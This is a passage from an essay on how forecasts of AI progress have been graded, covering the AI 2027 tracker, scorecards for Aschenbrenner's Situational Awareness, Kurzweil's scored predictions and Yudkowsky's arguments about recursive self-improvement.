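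Outsiders have used other methods. The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), run by someone in Hamburg with no connection to the *AI 2027* authors, follows 53 predictions. In spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 27 of the 53, or 51%. Leaving out the emerging and not yet testable predictions raises that share to 87%. Neither figure is a hit rate, because both include on-track predictions that haven't come true yet. The tracker also has no status for failed predictions, so the lowest rating one can get is "behind".

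The tracker's author thought that most of the predicted capabilities were arriving late, although only four predictions were marked "behind", and that the predicted security developments were arriving early. In AI 2027, a model called Agent-2 becomes dangerously good at hacking in early 2027. About a year before that, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own. If this pattern is real, a single multiplier for speed hides it, because the scenario would also have the order of events wrong.

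FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, had a different kind of stake. Its forecasters studied the authors' models before publication and concluded that superhuman coders would arrive later than the models predicted. A year later they wrote that a story they had found far-fetched now seemed "scarily close" to reality in many specifics. They also noted that the authors had moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025 and then "snapped back" in early 2026. These reversals make it harder to say which of the authors' forecasts to grade in a later check, though forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes.

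### Scorecards for Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that the American government would end up running a national project to build superintelligence. Jamie Harris graded the essay's predictions in March 2026 in *How did Leopold do* (Harris, 2026) and considered revenue the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the most generous figure Harris could find was $60 billion.

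A commenter replied that an error of less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially as it was not yet April. Harris agreed that the rating was a bit harsh and softened the wording. The commenter was right that the date mattered. If revenue grew as fast as that of the leading AI companies in 2025, nearly fivefold in a year, $60 billion in March would become about $90 billion by the end of June. Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was too high, those of the AI Digest survey respondents were much too low, and AI 2027 came close for OpenAI. But AI 2027 was forecasting less than a year ahead, while Aschenbrenner was forecasting two years ahead.

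One of Harris's readers built a scorecard that is updated as events unfold. At the essay's second anniversary, it listed three of eight predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as still open and two as too early to grade. The prediction marked wrong was that freely available models would fade while secret methods gave the United States a lasting lead. By then, Chinese companies were releasing open models that were, by the scorecard's estimate, three to six months behind the best American ones. A commenter thought the verdict was too strong because the open models were still well behind and investors evidently believed in the American lead. The grader replied that Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories depended on a lasting lead, and that a delay of a few months would not keep the technology from rivals.

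They were partly arguing about different claims. Open models plainly haven't faded, but a lead of a few months could still be decisive if takeoff is fast enough. The grader stated in advance that the verdict would change if the gap widened to more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. The *AI 2027 Tracker* states a similar condition for each of its predictions, but the authors' own gradings of AI 2027 do not.

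### Grading a scenario faster than its authors expected

AI 2027 describes faster progress than its authors' median forecasts, as they have repeatedly said. One of them wrote in the comments on *My AI Predictions for 2027* that the scenario was roughly at his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about a 20% chance of progress at least that fast. He therefore expected a pace below 1, so such a pace can't by itself show that he was wrong.

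Part of the reason is that people write scenarios as a series of plausible steps, and such a story can be much too fast as a whole. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking three. A writer who always picks the most likely next event describes a project that takes ten months. But the chance that every step takes one month is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and the typical project takes 18 months.

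Judging the authors' own forecasts, rather than the scenario, requires knowing the pace that their medians implied. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication, but Lifland's median was 2030. If he expected the whole path to stretch evenly, he was predicting 33–40% of the scenario's pace, and the 65% he reported in February 2026 would mean that AI was moving much faster than he had expected. Yet the authors' timelines grew longer during 2025. They may have expected reality to stay close to the scenario at first and fall behind later, in which case 65% was slower than they expected. They didn't publish a median path for 2025, so nobody can tell which reading is right.

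*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) avoids this problem. For each of five areas, including mathematics and video, it gives an easier forecast with about an 80% chance and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, about five of the ten forecasts should come true by the end of the year. Eight correct forecasts would suggest that AI was moving faster than the author expected, and two would suggest that it was moving more slowly. Kokotajlo values scenarios because writing out a whole story exposes gaps in one's thinking and raises new questions. Separate forecasts lose that benefit, but a scenario could also include a few probabilities.

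Forecasters who grade their own predictions know what they meant, care enough to do the work, and can find mistakes that outsiders would miss, such as the faulty graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their spreadsheet and alternative averages, and they gave themselves a far lower mark than the 86% Kurzweil gave himself. The many small choices about what to count are a bigger risk than false grades. Their reputation and some of their influence also depend on the outcome. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

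The simplest safeguard is to fix the list of predictions, the weights and the rule for failure before the results come in. In February the AI 2027 team partly did this by naming figures to watch for the end of 2026: AI research going 1.9 times as fast, and a leading company with $55 billion in yearly revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion. The company's value isn't quite settled, because Lifland later read the scenario as giving $3 trillion for that December. The team also gave two figures for METR's time horizon, about three working weeks from their original forecasting model and about a year from the newer one, so a result of ten weeks would be far above the first figure and far below the second.

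## What the checks changed in the debate about acceleration

In 2020 a curator of Less Wrong highlighted Armstrong's second grading of Kurzweil for the site's readers and described the site's outlook as "Post Kurzweil". By then Yudkowsky had spent over a decade arguing for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI, and against Kurzweil's smooth curves. There is less evidence than one might expect that Kurzweil's low grades caused the change in outlook, though they look like the obvious reason. Such evidence would include people who trusted the curves, saw the grades and changed their minds, or arguments against the curves that rest on the grades.

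### Positions that came before the checks

Yudkowsky had listed himself as an advocate of the intelligence explosion in September 2007, more than a year before he reposted the list of predictions for 2009. He had stopped extrapolating from curves even earlier. In November 2008 he recalled that he used to quote Moore's law and, like Moravec, extrapolate the year in which computers would match the brain's hardware. He gave this up because he realised that the date means little unless programmers copy the brain's algorithms. With any other design, the hardware they need depends on how clever they are. He came to see the exercise as a corruption of futurism, and afterwards made only qualitative predictions.

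On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote up to 2002 "completely obsolete", which suggests that much of his thinking changed around then. He thereby also disowns the failed early forecasts that Garfinkel later held against him, without specifically mentioning any of them.

The science journalist John Horgan later asked Yudkowsky, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, how his view of the Singularity differed from Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky gave eleven points, including that AI is a software problem, so nobody can use Moore's law to predict when it will arrive, and that good outcomes won't happen by default. None was about how Kurzweil's predictions had turned out. Another point was that the world changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, which conflicts with even the core claim of accelerating change. The gadgets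 that arrived later than Kurzweil predicted would have been useful evidence for this point, but Yudkowsky didn't mention them.

Sceptics had also already made up their minds. A few months before the list appeared on Overcoming Bias, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked in *The Singularity Is Far* whether anyone could name a pre-1950 forecast of the twenty-first century that didn't now seem mostly quaint. He was arguing from track records, but he relied on a general impression of them rather than a count.

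The nine volunteers' grades came out in January 2013, but Kurzweil's score had no evident connection with two decisions by the Singularity Institute around that time. The institute announced the same month that it would change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it also cut back on public outreach that year to concentrate on mathematical research.

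The checks may have had more effect on people who wrote no dated essays. Reader comments are the nearest thing to evidence about them, and they are mixed. One reader of *Disappointment in the Future* found the predictions much better than expected and called the title misleading. Another thought Kurzweil had understood the trends in electronics and should have stopped at describing them. When Slashdot covered the results for 2019, one reader considered 25% pretty good, and another said it was a mistake ever to have believed a futurist.

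### Curves and causes

Yudkowsky based his case against the curves on what produces them. Moore's law describes the output of human engineers. It is reasonable to extend it from 2008 to 2015 by assuming that engineers will go on working much as before, but extending it past the arrival of superhuman AI assumes that a doubling will still take 18 months when the designers think a million times faster.

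In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, posted a few days after the Kurzweil list, Yudkowsky called Moore's law "a red herring" for timing AI. He also proposed a test of whether a feedback loop is strong, which was to imagine Intel's engineers working with older or newer computers. He guessed that the next doubling would take 19 months instead of 18 if they could use only computers from 1998, and 17 months if they had computers from 2018. If he was right, the first of Kurzweil's two feedback loops, in which engineers use the best tools of one generation to make the next, hardly matters for chips.

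He then supposed that the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips they designed. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work take nine months by the calendar, and the 18 months after that take four and a half:

$$18 + 9 + 4.5 + \dots = 36 \text{ months}$$

Every later doubling therefore happens within three years. In continuous form, let *t* be calendar time and *y* the time that the engineers have experienced. Computer speed grows exponentially with the work they put in, and their experienced time passes at the speed of the computers, so, in suitable units,

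$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^{y} \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = -\ln(C - t)$$

where *C* is a constant. As the calendar approaches *C*, *y* grows without limit. Yudkowsky pointed out that physical limits would stop this and that the scenario wasn't realistic. He wanted only to show how much a strong loop changes the shape of a curve.

A reader objected that engineers have to simulate a chip before they make it, and that 1998 hardware couldn't simulate the most complex designs, so the existing loop was stronger than Yudkowsky thought. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together at negligible cost, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder. Hanson complained that the model was "extremely stark" and left out things that even the simplest models of economic growth include.

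This argument would be no stronger or weaker if all 31 items on the list had come true. The same goes for the longer treatise Yudkowsky published in 2013, in which he considers how much a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself, and looks for clues in the evolution of intelligence and the efficiency of human civilisation. In the interview with Horgan he put the central question as a number, *k*. If an AI makes an improvement, *k* is the size of the further improvement this lets it find, relative to the first. If *k* is 0.9, the gains shrink at each step and add up to ten times the first one, while at 1.1 they keep growing until something else stops them. Grading predictions about earrings or translating telephones doesn't measure *k*. The closest thing to a measurement is the estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, on which AI 2027 got its worst mark.

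The new theory was also harder to check than the old one. Hanson once suggested to Yudkowsky that they see whether his view fitted past growth rates. Yudkowsky was surprised, because it had never occurred to him that his view ought to produce numbers. A reader pointed out that a prediction without a date can't fail. Someone who says that people will upload their minds, but not when, can still claim in 2060 to be right. Yudkowsky reasonably answered that he had no basis for giving a date and saw no reason to pretend he did. As a result, Less Wrong's members, who were grading Kurzweil on 172 statements, had very little to grade in the theory many of them preferred.

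### One finding, two uses

The finding that people tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away influenced the debate more visibly than any of the grades given to Kurzweil's predictions. Bostrom (2014) says at the start of *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the dangers of advanced AI, that the book isn't about "technological acceleration". He avoids the word "singularity" because of its utopian overtones, and says the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously doesn't need fitted curves.

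A few pages later, he writes that the expected date of human-level AI has receded by one year per year since the 1940s, and calls two decades a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change. One of his reasons is that most technologies that will matter within five or ten years are already in limited use, so the public can judge whether a shorter forecast is plausible. He also quotes the phrase "as confident as they are diverse", describing predictions about AI, from "one recent study", the 2012 paper by Armstrong and Sotala, where it appears in the opening sentence.

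At least one check made it into Bostrom's book, though this wasn't a very independent endorsement, since Bostrom ran the institute where Armstrong worked. He still took the prospect of AI seriously. He argued that past over-optimism shows only that the problem was harder than the pioneers thought, which leaves open how hard it is. He reported surveys in which the median expert gave AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. He thought the remaining 10% was too low a probability for later dates, and added that AI researchers have a weak record of predicting progress in their own field.

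The finding became less precise as others repeated it. Bostrom and a colleague wrote in their survey of experts that predictions cluster around 25 years away no matter when one asks. In the database, about a third of the predictions fell between 16 and 25 years away, and people had made most of them within two decades of one another.

In 2014 the roboticist Brooks used the paper to calm fears about AI. He repeated its finding that experts' predictions didn't differ from other people's, and concluded that nobody knows, that people just guess, and that most predictions so far had been outright wrong. The last point is misleading, because only 15 of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012 and most of the others hadn't come due. Asked on Less Wrong, one of the paper's authors said Brooks had summarised it fairly. Grace didn't discover until 2016 that the comparison between experts and non-experts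 rested on a misread column.

Not every copy of the paper includes her correction. One on Open Philanthropy's website still has the mistaken comparison in its abstract. But the July 2016 version of Open Philanthropy's own review of AI forecasting cites the paper for the psychological research on when experts perform well, which didn't depend on the spreadsheet.

That review also proposes a good test of the receding date, which is to collect old forecasts of other technologies, such as intercontinental missiles, space flight, self-driving cars and quantum computers, and see whether those dates receded too. If forecasts of missiles and space flight also slipped by a year per year until shortly before they arrived, a receding date would be no sign that a technology isn't coming.

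Brooks and MIRI, the Singularity Institute's successor, drew opposite practical lessons from much the same evidence. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, began a 2013 essay for MIRI with a disagreement between Yudkowsky, who thought it obvious that self-improving AI would come in one to ten decades, and Aaronson, who thought a few thousand years more reasonable. Muehlhauser cited Armstrong and Sotala on why we should expect experts to be bad at predicting when AI will arrive. He concluded that nobody should be 70% confident that AI is less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it is more than 100 years away.

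Muehlhauser's two limits rule out Aaronson's position but not Yudkowsky's, although they sound even-handed. Someone can be sure that AI will come within 100 years without breaking either one. Muehlhauser admitted that he hadn't explained why he set them where he did. If forecasters can't foresee AI, the range of plausible dates should widen in both directions, but that doesn't by itself settle whether to prepare now. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a Less Wrong discussion of Bostrom's book, concluded more modestly that the research on expertise only gives people a reason to trust AI forecasts somewhat less than forecasts in general, because it doesn't show how much harder AI is to predict than other things.

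### Track records as credentials

People still cite Kurzweil's score of 86%, although no attempt to reproduce it has succeeded. The article Luu quoted, by Kurzweil's business partner Diamandis, has a headline about the Singularity happening by 2029. Diamandis opens with Kurzweil's supposedly excellent record and so offers the old predictions as a reason to believe the new one.

The grades don't seem to have changed Kurzweil's methods either. In 2001 he expected that within ten years, medical progress would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so on average they would stop getting closer to death. By 2016, according to Luu, he had moved the date to 2029. That is a shift of 18 years in 15, faster than the one year per year that Bostrom noticed for AI. Kurzweil had started from the claim that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year annually,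 but Luu gives the real figures as 0.3 years for the world and 0.2 for the United States. In a 2024 book, Kurzweil kept his old dates for human-level AI and the Singularity.

People in the rationalist community also use past forecasts as credentials. Alexander introduced AI 2027 on Astral Codex Ten by praising Kokotajlo's 2021 story and noting that OpenAI hired him a year later. He also mentioned that Lifland ranked first in a forecasting contest run by RAND, and that the firm of another team member, Jonas Vollmer, had invested early in Anthropic. He called the investment a "more practical form" of forecasting. It may be, but a single successful investment, picked out afterwards, is weak evidence of skill, just as the seven failures Anissimov cited were weak evidence against Kurzweil.

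Alexander was more careful than Diamandis. He named several of Kokotajlo's errors and warned that the team couldn't expect to be as lucky again. He hoped the scenario would either make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible or get people to say specifically why they disagreed. The authors' later gradings help with the second aim much more than a reputation does, because a critic can argue with each item.

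### Probabilities and signposts

The checks may have changed how people make forecasts, even if they didn't persuade people to switch theories. Many forecasters in the community now state probabilities, and outsiders keep public scorecards of scenarios such as AI 2027. These habits have other sources, though. In 1988, long before anyone graded Kurzweil's predictions, Hanson proposed betting on disputed questions. In his 2013 essay, Muehlhauser took his advice from Tetlock's research on forecasting. He told readers to attach probabilities to their forecasts so that others could score them, compare their forecasts with group averages, and give each scenario "signposts", events that would show whether the world was moving towards it.

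He also relayed Tetlock's idea of "adversarial collaboration", in which two camps agree in advance how much each should change its mind after a given result. Christiano and Yudkowsky did almost exactly this with their 2022 bet on the mathematical olympiad. The AI 2027 team came close to using signposts in February 2026, when it named revenue and other figures to watch for at the end of the year.

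The checks of Kurzweil are an example of what goes wrong without such habits. He gave no probabilities, so his graders could never tell how sure he had been. The curator who called the site "Post Kurzweil" saw two benefits in going over his predictions. They were a warning about mistakes the community might be making itself, and a tradition of checking might discourage nonsense, because pundits exaggerate when they don't expect anyone to come back later. The curator was unsure about the second benefit and put a question mark after "hopefully". Someone could test it by comparing forecasts from people who knew they would be graded with forecasts from people who didn't.

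### The return of the curves

The community never gave up extrapolation altogether. In his essay four months after the volunteers' grades came out, Muehlhauser cited Kurzweil as someone who had done it well. In 1989 the chess master David Levy had asked participants in the world computer chess championship when a program would beat the human world champion. One correctly said 1997, 13 named earlier years, and the other 29, two-thirds of the group, named later years or said "never". Kurzweil extended the trend in chess ratings and was only about a year off.

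Extrapolating a trend can also underestimate progress. Bostrom reported in 2014 that programs for the board game Go were improving by about one grade a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. A program beat the world's top-ranked player three years later. Simple extrapolation was about right for chess and much too slow for Go, while Kurzweil's forecasts about everyday gadgets were mostly too fast. Kurzweil also had to guess what people would buy, which may matter more than whether a forecaster extrapolates trends or reasons about causes.

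By the 2020s, AI forecasters were combining the two schools. AI 2027 extends measured trends, such as the length of task that a model can complete, up to the point where AI takes over AI research, and predicts an intelligence explosion after that. This avoids the contradiction that Yudkowsky saw in 2007, because the forecast doesn't depend on the curve keeping its shape once machines do the research. Yudkowsky had told Horgan that there was no graph of progress towards that point. The forecasters now think they have a rough one, although they disagree about how far along it the point lies.

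*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, returns to Kurzweil's way of measuring progress. It argues that AI that can speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted a century of progress in 25 years, an average of four times the usual pace. A century in five years would be 20 times. The new claim is bolder and, like his, depends on what counts as a century's worth of progress. But it gives a specific cause for the acceleration, AI doing research, which people can look for.

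Progress in 2025 and 2026 hasn't settled whether that cause is operating. Kokotajlo and his colleagues see a reason to expect the rest of their scenario in the fact that events are moving at more than half the pace it predicted. Sceptics can accept all those grades and reply that they cover only the part of the scenario in which progress is ordinary.

### Graders who share an outlook

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad lists institutes whose discussions of AI risk the idea of a singularity has influenced. They include the Future of Humanity Institute and AI Impacts, and he notes that the Singularity Institute is now MIRI. Staff at these three institutes ran or commissioned many of the checks of AI forecasts. A review by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gives a similar account of the field's origins, tracing AI Impacts' work back to the Future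 of Humanity Institute, MIRI, Moravec and Kurzweil. The reviewer had followed this "small field" since 2011 and felt he knew it well enough not to search the literature.

The same people often appear in different roles. The volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 included Kokotajlo, Zvi Mowshowitz (who blogs as thezvi) and Jaime Sevilla (later the director of Epoch AI). The curator had remarked that no one would grade the site's own members on Kurzweil's predictions. Within a few years, Kokotajlo and others in the community were grading Kokotajlo's own predictions.

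This overlap probably did little harm when the community's volunteers checked Kurzweil's predictions about gadgets. Luu, who distrusts the community's judgement, was even harsher on Kurzweil than the volunteers were. The overlap is more worrying when members forecast AI, because people who read the same blogs may make the same mistakes. If the errors of 100 forecasters have an average correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for dependent predictions they are equivalent to only about two independent forecasters, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

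Respondents to AI Digest's survey, many of them worried about AI, and the AI 2027 team both overestimated how much the public would care about AI. This is some evidence of a shared blind spot.

Bringing in outsiders wouldn't necessarily fix this. Although the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had excellent records on other subjects, they underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks by more than the experts did. They would have been a useful check on the community's forecasts of public opinion, but a poor one on its forecasts of AI's abilities.
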